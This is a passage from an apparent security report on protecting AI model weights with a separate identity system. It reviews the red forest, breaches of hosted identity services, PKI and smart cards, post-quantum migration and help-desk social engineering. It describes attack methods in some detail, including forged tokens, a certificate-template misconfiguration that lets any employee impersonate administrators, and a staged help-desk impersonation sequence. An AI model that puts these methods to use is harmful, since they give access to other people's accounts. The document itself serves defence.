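If an attacker now breaks an employee's laptop to lure an administrator into logging in, the administrator's Tier 0 account will not work on it. A technician with a Tier 2 account fixes the laptop instead. The attacker may steal the technician's password hash, which could open other workstations but not the directory. Security Boulevard adds that a company with several forests can cut its trust links to a breached one, so it does not have to rebuild everything.

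The red forest did not make the production forest itself harder to break into. An attacker who took over a production directory server through a software flaw or a stolen backup controlled every account in that forest without needing to steal an administrator's credentials.

### Why Microsoft withdrew the advice

The SolarWinds attack is unlikely to have hastened Microsoft's decision to retire the red forest, though Mar-Elia suspects it did. In that attack, hackers hid malware in updates to widely used network software and moved from some victims' own directories into their cloud services. The attack became public only on December 13, 2020. Microsoft's retirement notice is undated, but myseq's *Retirement of Enhanced Security Admin Environment ESAE* (2020), a post on a personal blog, shows that it was online by December 5.

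joeware's *ESAE (aka Red Forest) is finally dead. About time* (2020) quotes Microsoft's original wording, which described ESAE projects as "often detrimental to overall security posture". They were expensive and hard to use and support. They protected only Active Directory administrators, and only with preventive controls, which block attacks but do not detect them.

The current notice, Microsoft's *Enhanced Security Admin Environment*, is milder and focuses more on the move to the cloud. Microsoft designed the red forest when most companies ran their directories on their own servers, so it left out the administrators of cloud services and employees with access to sensitive business data. Microsoft now prefers cloud-based protections because companies can deploy them faster, extend them to more people and maintain them with less capital. It still warns that keeping a red forest adds risk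 because of its complexity and running costs.

### The exceptions

Under the same notice, organizations whose networks are cut off from cloud services, such as some operators of critical infrastructure, may keep an existing red forest. Other users have "no urgency" to replace theirs if it works as intended, though Microsoft wants them to add its newer protections for the people the red forest does not cover.

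These exceptions mostly concern red forests that already exist. Microsoft advises an isolated organization without one to tighten its existing directory instead. Petri's *How Microsoft Evolved from Active Directory Red Forest*, by contrast, describes the design as still valid for organizations with strict security requirements and enough money to maintain it. Microsoft's notice also covers cloud versions of the design, so the "Red Tenant" for administrators that Naunheim describes would also be a custom arrangement for exceptional cases.

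Microsoft also makes an exception for itself. It "still operates a similar architecture internally", with dedicated staff and support processes, because providing cloud services to organizations worldwide has extreme security requirements. The notice gives no further details.

The closest public description dates from 2019, before the retirement, and it is unclear whether it covers the same architecture. Microsoft had built what it called a high-risk environment, which did not depend on outside systems, teams or services. Administrators could reach it only from locked-down laptops and had a separate identity for each service they managed. Their extra privileges normally lasted four to eight hours. Email and web browsing ran in a separate virtual machine on the same laptop, so administrators did not have to carry two laptops.

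This took a lot of work. A dedicated team supported more than 40,000 administrators around the clock, and the laptops were built on a separate manufacturing line. After three years, Microsoft still struggled to deliver them securely to some remote countries. It had also won over its auditors, who in 2017 could not run most of their standard tests because the laptops were so restricted.

Microsoft has continued to invest in this kind of isolation. In September 2024, it reported that it had deployed more than 15,000 locked-down devices in three months and had isolated its corporate network from virtual networks with access to its backend systems.

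### What replaced the red forest

The successor, the Enterprise Access Model, divides a company's systems into "planes" instead of tiers. In Microsoft's *Enterprise access model*, Tier 0 becomes the control plane and now covers everything that decides who has access, including network controls where a company relies on them. Tier 1 splits into a management plane, for tools that IT staff use across the company, and a data and workload plane, for individual applications and their data. Tier 2 becomes the set of routes by which people and software reach those applications. As in the tier model, the main rule is that nobody should be able to control a higher plane from a lower one. A newer version from Microsoft adds AI agents to the list of users.

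The practical steps are in Microsoft's *Security rapid modernization plan*, which keeps much of what surrounded the red forest.

| Red forest practice | What the modernization plan does with it |
|---|---|
| Separate accounts for administrators | Keeps it, and disables email on these accounts |
| Dedicated workstations | Keeps it, for every privileged account |
| MFA for administrators | Keeps it, and adds cloud administrators |
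| Regular review of who holds privileges | Keeps it, and adds roles that expire after a limited time |
| A separate forest for administrator accounts | Drops it |
| One-way trust from production | Drops it along with the forest |

Microsoft's *Implement privileged access plan* also covers weaknesses that a separate forest did not address. Under the plan, companies should block old login methods that cannot require a second factor, with any exceptions expiring within a year, and stop employees from giving outside applications access to company data. The plan reserves the strictest protection for routes to the control plane or to administration of a whole tenant.

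As the table shows, Microsoft kept most of the red forest's working practices but dropped the separate directory, the part relevant to whether a second identity system is needed. This suggests a bigger change than updating an old design for the cloud, which is how defenders of separation sometimes describe it.

But Microsoft still recommends separate directories in some cases. In its guidance on isolation within a single tenant, it tells customers to put a resource in a different tenant, with different top administrators, if they must be certain that the original tenant's top administrators cannot manage it. Microsoft recommends this for backups, because an attacker who takes over the main tenant could otherwise destroy the backups the company needs for recovery. Model weights need a similar barrier, though mainly to prevent copying rather than destruction.

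### What practitioners thought of it

Many specialists welcomed the retirement. The blogger behind joeware, a longtime Active Directory expert, had never thought the red forest worthwhile. In his view, the design assumed that a company ran its production forest badly but would somehow run the red forest well. He recalls hearing a Microsoft consultant tell a customer to add a red forest account to the production forest's Domain Admins group. He laughed and walked away, presumably because that group can't directly include accounts from another domain. Microsoft's training unit uses the same membership as an example. If Microsoft's own experts struggled with these details, many customers probably did too.

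myseq had evaluated the design in 2018 and considered it secure but too expensive for most companies. Mar-Elia's complaints are more practical. Many management tools worked poorly across forests, or not at all, and the design ignored people who administered applications instead of infrastructure. He thought a whole extra forest was a lot of overhead for a fairly modest gain.

The red forest was also easy to undermine. A Security Boulevard article, written by an employee of a vendor of competing tools, warned that a single permission granted ad hoc could leave the whole design vulnerable. In smaller companies, where one person often manages servers, laptops and the directory, each administrator might need several accounts.

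On the other side, a commenter on joeware's post who had run large directories for 20 years said the tiered model worked very well when people understood it. He used it everywhere he went, combined with temporary privileges. He also accused the blogger of leaving out Microsoft's statements that its new advice was for "most organizations" and that Microsoft still used the design itself. His experience supports tiers more than it supports a separate forest, since a company can use tiers without a separate forest.

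Several critics also distrusted Microsoft's motives because the replacement relies heavily on cloud services that Microsoft sells. Another commenter thought the new documents read like a marketing pitch. Mar-Elia shared some of this suspicion but found the new strategy sensible overall. He mainly doubted whether companies that had balked at tiers would manage something with even more components.

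There seem to be no reliable figures on how many companies deployed a red forest. Mar-Elia writes that many companies never adopted tiers or a red forest, or did so only in part. Mickey Bresman (2021), in *Microsoft's Red Forest Is End of Life, What Now?*, reports that interest had grown in the years before the retirement. ADMIN's *Secure Active Directory with the rapid modernization plan* (2024) says many companies still use the design. None of these sources gives a number, and nobody has published a comparison of break-ins at companies with and without a red forest. Microsoft's judgment that the projects were often harmful therefore rests on its extensive consulting experience, which outsiders cannot check.

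### How far the precedent applies to model weights

The red forest put administrators' accounts in a separate forest, but employees, servers and applications still depended on the production forest. An attacker who took over the production forest by another route could reach everything in it. A weight enclave with its own directory would separate both its users' accounts and the weights from the corporate directory, so it would gain more from separation than most red forests did. That weakens Mar-Elia's point about modest gains.

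The objection that separation takes too much work applies to a weight enclave more than advocates might expect. Microsoft's training unit promotes the red forest as a simple improvement with a small footprint, few accounts and no effect on anyone outside IT operations. Advocates of a weight enclave make nearly the same argument about a directory with 80 accounts. But a few accounts can still mean a lot of work. The red forest's accounts had to manage the whole production forest, so permissions, tools and habits across the company had to change to suit them.

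An enclave does not have to manage anything outside itself. It needs no trust link to the corporate directory, and its management tools can run entirely inside it. But engineers need to bring in code and data and take out results, and someone has to design and maintain each route in or out. A company that only loads finished weights onto machines that serve customers may need very few routes. If researchers move files in and out all day, the company should expect the kind of friction that made red forests unpopular.

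The red forest protected only one kind of administrator while companies were creating others in the cloud. An enclave could fail in the same way. Suppose the company rents the enclave's machines from a cloud provider and manages the rental with corporate accounts. A corporate cloud administrator might then be able to copy a disk that holds the weights without logging in to the enclave. To avoid this, the security team should list every person, cloud role and automated job that can read the weights, and update the list whenever the infrastructure changes.

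Microsoft's complaint about preventive controls applies to any separate directory that nobody monitors, so the AI developer has to assign someone to monitor the enclave's logins.

The shift to the cloud matters less for an air-gapped enclave, which closely resembles the isolated environments that Microsoft exempts. If the weights are in a commercial cloud, copying the old Active Directory design would be a mistake, because it would not cover the cloud roles that can reach them. A dedicated tenant is a better fit.

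Microsoft's exception for itself is some of the best evidence in favor of separation, since few companies know better how hard a separate system is to run. Microsoft made the exception because a break-in would endanger customers all over the world, which resembles an AI company's reason for protecting weights from state hackers. But Microsoft can afford a large support organization. An AI company with 80 enclave users needs a much smaller one, though it still needs enough staff to fix a broken workstation on a Friday night, so that an engineer isn't tempted to find another way in.

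The precedent counts most strongly against partial separation, in which a company gives the enclave's administrators their own directory but lets the researchers who can read the weights keep using their corporate accounts. Like the red forest, this arrangement would protect the administrators' credentials, but an attacker who controlled the corporate identity provider could still log in as a researcher and read the weights.

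## Who should run the second system, and on what credentials?

If everyone who can read the weights gets an enclave account, a server has to check their logins. The company can rent a hosted identity service, such as Microsoft's Entra ID or Okta, or install identity software on machines it runs itself. The choice partly determines who else could forge a login, because whoever operates the service usually holds its signing keys.

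### What customers of hosted services could not prevent

Customers of a hosted service have to live with the vendor's mistakes.

In January 2022, hackers controlled a support engineer's workstation at Sitel, an Okta contractor, for 25 minutes. According to Okta (2022), they opened two customers' tenants through a support tool but failed to change any settings or reset any passwords. The customers had no say in how Sitel protected its computers. Okta began notifying them only two months later, after it learned that the hackers had taken screenshots.

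An intruder spent nearly three weeks in Okta's support system in the fall of 2023 and accessed files from 134 customers. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that some files contained session tokens, which the intruder used to take over sessions at five customers. Customers could have removed the tokens before uploading their files, but they had no way to secure the Okta account the intruder used. Its password had probably leaked through an Okta employee's personal Google account.

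In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins to email accounts at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, found that a flaw in Microsoft's systems let a key for consumer accounts open business accounts too. Customers could not revoke the signing key, and their passwords and security keys did not block forged logins.

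*One Token to rule them all* describes a flaw Mollema found in July 2025 that could have made him an administrator of nearly any Entra ID tenant. The flaw involved tokens that Microsoft's services use to act on behalf of users. Customers' login policies did not apply to these tokens, so no setting could have protected a tenant. Microsoft told The Stack that it had found no evidence of abuse.

The Okta break-ins gave the hackers access to only a few customers' tenants or sessions, but a frontier AI company would be an obvious target for an intruder who could reach only a few customers. The Microsoft cases are more worrying for a weight enclave, because even perfect configuration did not reduce a tenant's exposure.

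### What goes wrong on a company's own servers

Companies that run their own login servers have lost control of them too. In December 2020, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warned in *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* that hackers had stolen keys from organizations' own single sign-on systems and could use them to impersonate any user. Some had exploited a previously unknown flaw in VMware's identity servers. Others had gained enough privileges to create their own keys or a fake login system. The NSA noted that federated login depends on the customer's own servers, and did not blame the design of federation itself.

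The SolarWinds hackers used the same technique. Smith (2021), in *Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity*, told the US Senate that Microsoft had notified 60 customers that the hackers had compromised them. He said the hackers had forged login tokens in 15 percent of cases, and that every attack Microsoft identified had begun in an organization's on-premises systems. Smith is president of Microsoft, which sells the main alternative to on-premises servers. He also said most of the affected government agencies lacked basic protections such as MFA. His figures are weak evidence of how an isolated server with 80 users would have fared.

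A company can keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the key without releasing it. This would prevent the kind of leak that Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) suggested as a possible explanation for the 2023 theft, in which the key left an isolated network in a file of debugging data. Microsoft later admitted that it had never found a file containing the key. Even with this protection, an attacker who controls the login server can use the module to sign forged statements for as long as they have access, so the server still belongs in Tier 0.

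The software also needs constant attention. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, fixed 20 flaws over two weeks in August 2026, four of which let attackers take over accounts, according to Expert Insights' *Keycloak Fixed 20 CVEs in Two Weeks, Four Allowing Account Takeover*. The worst let an attacker reset a user's password without logging in or clicking the link in the reset email. Another critical flaw followed in November. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-117691* (2026) describes it as a failure to check signatures properly in SAML, a common format for login statements.

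An enclave doesn't need many of the features that contained these flaws. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, lists a February flaw in which Keycloak kept accepting statements from an outside identity provider after an administrator had disabled that provider, and a similar flaw from March. An enclave that never connected an outside provider was not exposed to either, and one that enrols people in person can turn off emailed password resets. Other flaws are harder to avoid. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:19596* (2026) describes a May update that fixed an account takeover through WebAuthn, the standard that websites use for hardware security keys.

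### Patches, staff, logs and outages

Hosted services usually fix flaws faster. After Mollema reported the flaw he had found, Microsoft fixed it for all its customers within three days, and SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying customers did not need to do anything. Keycloak's fix for the password-reset flaw protected only companies that installed it. CERT-FR's *Vulnérabilité dans KeyCloak* (2026), a French government warning about that flaw, appeared on November 20, three months after the August release.

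Inside an air gap, where a hosted service is not an option, somebody also has to carry in each update and check it. A late update is less dangerous there than on a hosted login service, which anyone in the world can send requests to. An attacker has to reach the enclave's network before they can attack the server.

A self-run system needs at least two people who can each read a list of 20 fixes, recognize the ones that matter and install them the same day, so that someone can do this when one is away. A company that can't guarantee this is probably safer with a hosted service, at least up to SL3.

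Customers of hosted services often see only part of what happens in their accounts. The State Department noticed the 2023 email theft because it paid extra for a log of mailbox access and had written its own alert for that log. An attacker who exploited Mollema's flaw could have read a tenant's directory without leaving any record in the tenant's logs. The vendor can also miss evidence in its own logs. Okta's investigators spent 14 days looking at the wrong type of log entry in 2023, until a customer, BeyondTrust, gave them a suspicious network address.

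A company with its own server can log every login and keep the records for years, whereas Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have shown how its key was stolen. But a company with its own server also has to write its own alerts, and it won't have a shared provider's thousands of other customers, who might notice an attack first.

Outages affect both options. On January 9, 2025, a faulty update locked customers out of the web console for an Okta product that controls access to servers, but programs that connected to the product directly kept working. In April 2026, according to Okta's *System Status*, a fault at a third party disrupted Okta's support and status websites, where customers would look for help during an outage.

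Efforts to avoid outages can weaken security. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had replaced its consumer signing keys by hand, and stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process was linked to a major cloud outage. Microsoft had planned to retire the stolen key in March 2021, which would have made it useless to the hackers two years later. Replacing a key is less risky for an enclave with 80 users than for a service with a billion, because the enclave can do it on a Sunday and cope if logins fail for an hour.

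### Buying the second system from the same vendor

If a company had used one Entra tenant for its corporate login and another for its enclave, Mollema's flaw would have exposed both. An attacker could have become an administrator of each, so requiring both logins would not have helped. A second tenant from the same vendor can still be enough at SL3, but at SL4 it leaves the company exposed to flaws like Mollema's.

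The gap is smaller if the two services use different signing keys. Microsoft runs separate "national clouds" for particular governments and countries. Mollema thought these were probably safe from an attacker in the public cloud because they have their own keys, though he couldn't test this without access to one. An AI company may not qualify for a national cloud, but it can ask any vendor which tenants share a signing key.

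A second hosted vendor removes this shared cause of failure if the enclave requires both logins. If the enclave accepts only the second vendor's login, the company is exposed to that vendor's mistakes instead of the first vendor's.

Buying software from the same vendor carries less risk than buying a service. If the company runs Microsoft's Active Directory on its own machines inside the enclave, Microsoft does not hold the enclave's keys, and stolen Microsoft cloud keys would not work there. The two systems would still share software flaws, but an attacker would have to get into the enclave's network to exploit them there.

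Separate keys don't help if a program accepts either one. Microsoft ran its consumer and business logins as separate systems with separate keys, but in 2018 it began publishing both sets of keys at one address for applications that serve both groups. According to Microsoft's account of the theft, its email developers assumed a software library would check which system a key belonged to, but the library checked only that the signature was valid. An AI company could make the same mistake by publishing its corporate and enclave keys together, so enclave machines should store only the enclave's own trust root.

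### A company-run PKI with smart cards

Many of these attacks worked because applications accepted a login server's signed statement without checking the user's own credential. A PKI lets the enclave's machines check that credential themselves.

A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular person, usually with an expiry date. The matching private key can be on a smart card, a plastic card with a small processor. Some governments run large systems of this kind for their staff. An AI company could set up a small one as follows:

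1. Staff create a root authority on a computer that never connects to a network, and lock it in a safe that takes two people to open. Every enclave machine stores the root's certificate as its trust root.
2. They use the root to sign a certificate for an issuing authority, a server inside the enclave that signs certificates for people. If an attacker takes over that server, staff can cancel its certificate and approve a replacement without changing the trust root on every machine.
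3. An engineer comes in person with proof of identity. Her card generates a private key that never leaves it, and the issuing authority signs a certificate for the matching public key.
4. An administrator links that exact certificate to her account in the enclave's directory. Linking by email address alone is risky, because anyone who obtained a certificate with her address could then log in as her.

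To log in, the engineer inserts her card and types a PIN. The machine sends a random challenge, which the card signs. The machine checks the signature against the public key in her certificate, then checks that a chain of signatures connects the certificate to the stored root. It also confirms that the certificate is not on the revocation list, a signed list of cancelled certificates that the issuing authority publishes, perhaps once a week. Finally, it finds her account and applies its permissions.

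If a machine can't get a current revocation list, it should refuse the login. Otherwise, an attacker with a stolen card and PIN could keep using them by blocking the list.

### What a PKI removes and what it adds

An attacker who controls the corporate identity provider can't pass these checks, because they don't rely on anything the provider signs. The company loses this protection if it connects the cards to its single sign-on system, as many products allow. The provider then checks the card and sends applications its usual signed statement, which the attacker could forge without a card.

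Smart cards can also make a hosted service safer. A company could keep its enclave accounts in a dedicated cloud tenant but also require a smart card, which the enclave's gateway would check directly. A forged login from the vendor would then not be enough to get in, so the card would provide the independent check that a cloud tenant lacks at SL4. The company would have to run a certificate authority and a gateway, but not a full identity provider.

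The enclave still has a trust root, because whoever controls the issuing authority can create a certificate in anyone's name. But an issuing authority does much less than a login service, which must always be online. One that renews certificates for 80 people and issues them to 30 newcomers each year signs about two a week. The company can switch it on for one session a week, with two people present, to sign new certificates and the revocation list. Machines need certificates more often, so they should get theirs from a separate issuing authority.

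The second system needs staff to maintain it. If they forget to sign a new revocation list before the old one expires, every machine refuses every login. The offline root has its own list, for cancelled issuing authorities, which is easy to forget because it may need a new signature only twice a year. When an engineer leaves, an administrator has to disable her account immediately, because the next weekly list may be six days away. The company also needs a procedure for lost cards as strict as the original enrolment.

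Resetting a password after a break-in does not cancel a certificate, so an attacker who has obtained one in an engineer's name can use it until it expires or someone finds and revokes it.

Misconfiguring a certificate template is probably the most dangerous mistake. Microsoft's certificate software uses templates to determine who may request a certificate, what it can be used for and who chooses the name on it. Suppose an administrator creates a template for web servers and lets requesters type in the name, since every server has a different one. Later, somebody opens the template to all employees and makes its certificates valid for logins. Any employee can now request a certificate in the name of the most powerful administrator and log in as that person.

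Each of those settings makes sense in some template, so a reviewer who checks them one by one may miss the problem. An enclave can avoid it by using a single template for people, which takes names from the directory and requires an officer to approve every request.

### Hardware security keys registered with the enclave

A company can also do without certificates for people. Each engineer registers a hardware security key in person, and the enclave stores its public key with her account, as the export gate does for approvers. If 80 users have two keys each, the company only has to maintain a list of 160 public keys.

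| | Smart cards and a company-run PKI | Hardware keys registered with the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Who could create a credential in someone else's name | Whoever controls the issuing authority or its templates | Whoever can edit the list of keys |
| What a machine needs to check a login | The root certificate, a current revocation list and the account record | Access to the list of keys |
| How staff cancel a credential | Disable the account and revoke the certificate | Delete the key from the list |
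| Where it works best | Computer logins, network equipment and large numbers of servers | Web pages and remote command lines |
| Most likely mistake | An expired list or a careless template | A key that nobody removed |

Hardware keys are the simpler choice for a small enclave with one gateway. Their main drawback is that they usually work through a login page, whose server checks the key and sends signed statements to the other machines. This makes the server a small identity provider, and an attacker who took it over could forge logins for the whole enclave. With smart cards, each machine can check the card itself, which is more useful on an air-gapped network with thousands of machines at several sites.

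The enclave will need a PKI for its machines in any case, and many hardware keys can also act as smart cards. A company could therefore start with registered keys and add certificates for people later, without buying new devices.

With either method, the company should make sure the supplier has no copy of the secrets. In 2011, tens of millions of people used SecurID tokens from the security company RSA, which displayed a new login code at short intervals. The token and the login server each calculated the code from a shared secret. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, hackers stole these secrets, and the security industry links the theft to the group that later used Microsoft's signing key. Customers could have lost much of the tokens' protection even if they kept every token and server safe.

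When a smart card or security key generates its own private key, the supplier has no copy that could be stolen. But if the chip's random numbers are predictable, anyone who knows the pattern can calculate the private key. Enclave staff should therefore buy the devices directly from the manufacturer and check that each one is genuine before registering it.

### Changing the cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Anthropic (2026) did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, rather than in several years, and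 their critical systems sooner. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and five other companies had supported a US government call to speed up this change.

A company that runs its own PKI has to plan its migration without knowing whether an attacker can break its current algorithms. Most certificates today use RSA or elliptic curves, which the post-quantum standards replace. If an attacker could break the algorithm that the root uses, keeping the root's private key in a safe would not help. The attacker could calculate the key from the public certificate, set up their own issuing authority and create a certificate for anyone, and the enclave's issuing authority would have no record of it.

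Hosted services face the same problem, but the vendor does most of the work. The Entra ID token that Mollema published in 2025 used an RSA signature, for example. Microsoft has to replace such signatures for all its customers, who can only wait for it to finish. A company with its own PKI can move sooner, but it has to do the following itself:

1. List every certificate, card, machine and program that creates or checks signatures.
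2. Create a new root and issuing authority with a post-quantum algorithm, and install the new root on every machine alongside the old one.
3. Buy cards that support the new algorithm. NIST's main post-quantum signature standard produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve method, which may be too much for older cards and readers.
4. Enrol everyone again in person and link the new certificates to their accounts.
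5. Remove the old root from every machine.

A company gets the full protection only when none of its machines accept the old root, because an attacker who can forge old signatures can log in to any machine that still does. Companies usually keep an old root because some equipment can't handle the new signatures, so they should look for such equipment first.

A small PKI is much easier to migrate to a new algorithm. At half an hour per person, re-enrolling 80 people takes 40 hours, while re-enrolling 5,000 employees would take 2,500. The enclave can migrate first if it doesn't share a certificate authority with the rest of the company. Registered hardware keys have no root certificate to replace, but the company would still need login software that supports the new algorithm, and new keys if the old ones can't run it.

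The company may also have to migrate more than once. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at cryptanalysis, since the move to new algorithms is still under way. In the best case, he expects people to gain real confidence in the algorithms that survive. Until then, a company that runs its own PKI should choose an algorithm that NIST has already standardized, and practice replacing the root before it has to do so in a hurry.

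## Do help desks and account recovery reconnect the two systems?

Account recovery gives a new credential to an engineer who has lost her smart card or security key, once she proves who she is some other way. An attacker who can pass that check doesn't need the original card or key. An identity system is therefore no stronger than its weakest reset procedure, and two systems that share a reset procedure are not really separate.

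If the two logins fail independently, an enclave that requires both has a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, as calculated earlier. If one help desk can reset both, and an attacker has a 3 percent chance each year of deceiving it, the risk rises to 0.03 + (0.97 × 0.001), or about 3.1 percent, roughly thirty times as high.

### How resets join the two systems

A shared help desk is the most obvious way the two systems get reconnected. The company might let its corporate help desk register new keys for the enclave because it already answers calls around the clock. A caller who can pass as an engineer may then get credentials for both systems in one conversation. The help desk's staff, its software and any contractor that runs it also become part of the enclave's Tier 0.

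Corporate email is easier to overlook. If reset codes go to an engineer's work address, anyone with her corporate login can read them, as with the codes that AWS emails to approvers. Goodwin's *Hackers Are Calling* (2026), a law firm's warning about a campaign against financial institutions, describes attackers who used compromised email accounts to reset passwords for applications that had their own logins outside single sign-on. The attackers then deleted the confirmation messages so that the owners wouldn't notice.

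The third link is enrolment. If enclave staff enrol anyone the personnel record lists on the training team, an attacker who can edit that record can add a fake member or change a real member's photo and phone number. The July 2025 version of FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory on a criminal group that targets large companies and their help desks, says the group sometimes creates new identities in a victim's systems and supports them with fake social media profiles. A manager who knows the newcomer should therefore vouch for them in person.

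### What callers obtained from help desks

In September 2023, Scattered Spider called the IT help desk of the casino company MGM Resorts. According to Pindrop's *How Attackers Exploit Trust in the Hospital Help Desk*, the callers used details from LinkedIn and earlier data breaches to impersonate employees, and persuaded the help desk to reset credentials. MGM refused to pay a ransom. It suffered a ten-day outage and lost more than $100 million in earnings.

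The best-documented calls are the subject of a lawsuit. Clorox, a household goods company, suffered a cyberattack in August 2023 and sued its help desk contractor, Cognizant, in 2025. The complaint, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), alleges that a caller asked for credentials and received them with "no authentication questions asked". Business Today's *Clorox blames Cognizant for cyberattack, sues for $380M* (2025) reports that the hacker allegedly called twice as the same employee, mentioned trouble with remote access on the second call, and got the employee's Okta password reset.

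Partial transcripts in Clorox's suit against Cognizant allegedly show help desk staff resetting passwords without asking for an employee number or a manager's name (Insurance Journal, *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*, 2025). Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it only for a narrow range of help desk services, and that it had performed them reasonably. Clorox puts the damage at $380 million. In March 2026, a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case proceed (Atkins, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, 2026). Early reports linked the attack to Scattered Spider, but SecurityWeek notes that nobody has confirmed this.

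Even if Cognizant's staff had asked those questions, a prepared caller might have known the answers. Pindrop reports that in April 2024 the US health department warned that people were calling hospital help desks and giving names, departments and employee numbers found in public sources. Pindrop sells products against voice fraud, so it benefits when phone calls look dangerous, but the warning came from the government.

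The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) faced a better-prepared impostor in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told Parliament that the attackers "appeared as an individual, with their details", rather than just asking for a new password. He also said that a third party was part of the point of entry (Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025)). His account fits a call to an outsourced help desk but doesn't prove there was one. M&S noticed the intruders two days later, shut down many of its own systems and expected to lose £300 million in profit before insurance. The Co-op, another retailer, also suffered an attack (Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *UK economic security* (2025)).

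Norman said that 50,000 people worked on M&S's systems and that an attacker needed to be lucky with only one of them. A help desk serving that many people cannot recognize its callers, but the staff of an enclave with 50 users can know them all by sight.

### How Scattered Spider prepares a call

FBI and CISA describe a sequence that explains why better questions are a weak defense:

1. The group calls a help desk to learn what it requires for a password reset.
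2. It makes more calls, to employees and help desks, to collect those details about one person.
3. It calls again as that person and asks the help desk to reset the password, move MFA to a device it controls, or both.
4. It takes over the person's single sign-on account and registers its own login devices.

In the past, the group sometimes went further and added its own identity provider to the victim's SSO tenant, which let it log in as any user. The FBI and CISA have not identified this as a current technique, but it shows how one reset can lead to control of the whole corporate login.

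The advisory recommends phishing-resistant MFA and training against deceptive calls but gives no procedure for verifying a caller. Even hardware keys don't protect an account if the help desk will register an attacker's key to it.

### Cloned voices

In August 2026, callers targeted the hedge funds Point72, Millennium, Two Sigma and Citadel. Cohen (2026) reports in *Point72, Citadel among hedge funds hit by AI vishing attacks* that the attackers used AI voice cloning. According to 赵 in *黑客浪潮袭击华尔街*, Two Sigma said it had blocked the attack, and Point72 found no early sign that client data had leaked. 赵's details about cloning come from an executive who sells IT services to hedge funds and was describing attacks on Wall Street generally. He said hackers who once targeted at most 50 people in one operation could now target 1,000.

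It is less clear whether the cloned voices reached help desks. Gurov (2026), in *Thwarting the AI Vishing Attacks That Targeted Point72, Citadel, Two Sigma*, says they did, but he is the security chief of HYPR, which sells identity checks. Other coverage describes calls to employees. McWalters (2026), in *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*, describes a help desk call in an executive's cloned voice only as a hypothetical.

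Callers can succeed without voice cloning. In December 2025, somebody posing as a physician told a help desk that he couldn't log in and had patients waiting. Staff reset the physician's password and MFA, and the caller redirected the physician's salary (Briefly's *Payroll pirates conned the help desk, stole employee's pay*). Small teams have relied on colleagues to recognize an engineer's voice, and cloning mainly removes that safeguard.

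### NIST's recovery rules

NIST recognizes four general methods of account recovery. Its limits on them suit a public website better than a weight enclave.

| Method | NIST's main requirement | Use in a weight enclave |
|---|---|---|
| A code the user saved at enrolment | At least 64 random bits; works once | Only if the code stays in a safe |
| A code sent on request | At least six digits; valid for 10 minutes by text or phone call, 24 hours by email | Unsafe if the corporate login opens the mailbox |
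| A code sent to a trusted contact | Similar, with up to 24 more hours | Unsafe for the same reason |
| A repeat of the original identity check | Consistent with the level of the first check | Suitable if staff do it in person |

NIST defines three levels of login assurance, and the highest requires a hardware credential whose secret key cannot be copied off the device. But account recovery can be much weaker than the login. Unless the user proved her identity at the highest of NIST's three proofing levels, two codes obtained by different methods are enough to recover the account. An attacker with access to an engineer's corporate mailbox and a printed code from her desk could therefore replace her hardware key through a recovery process that complies with the standard.

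At the highest proofing level, anyone recovering an account must provide a fingerprint or other biometric that matches one recorded during an attended, on-site enrolment. The enclave should enrol everyone at this level and store the biometric records itself, because an attacker could alter records in the corporate personnel system.

### A recovery procedure for the enclave

The best protection is to make recovery rare. NIST wants users to have at least two means of logging in. If a user loses one but still has another, NIST treats the replacement as adding a credential, not recovering an account. An engineer with a spare key can log in with it and register a replacement without anyone having to judge whether she is who she says she is. Enclave staff should issue the spare at enrolment and store it in a sealed bag in a safe at the enclave. The key should require a PIN that only she knows.

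If she loses both keys, recovery could work as follows:

1. She reports the loss, and the officer on duty disables both keys immediately. NIST considers leaving a stolen credential active usually worse than cancelling a good one by mistake. RAND wants reporting to be easy and blameless from SL2 upward, since an engineer who fears punishment may spend a day searching first.
2. She comes to the enclave in person. Two custodians, staff whom the company has appointed for this task, check her passport and compare her face and fingerprint with the enrolment record.
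3. The custodians notify her, her manager and the other enclave users.
4. Everyone waits 24 hours, during which any of them can object.
5. Both custodians approve the change with their own hardware keys, and she registers a new key and a new spare. She cannot copy weights for another week.

The waiting period works only if the warning reaches the real engineer. NIST requires notices to at least two addresses if the user has them, and a letter by post for recovery at the highest login level. A letter will probably arrive after the 24-hour wait ends, and an attacker may delete an email. The custodians should also call a personal number that she gave at enrolment.

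Meeting in person makes an attack harder but not impossible. 赵 reports that, according to Google's security unit, some attackers entered company offices this year disguised as IT staff. The custodians therefore need to check the enrolment record even when the visitor has a badge and a convincing story.

Under this procedure, someone who loses both keys while traveling can't work on the weights until she returns. M&S accepted a similar restriction while it rebuilt. Norman said that in the early stages staff could work on its systems only from inside a protected data center.

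### Sealed emergency accounts

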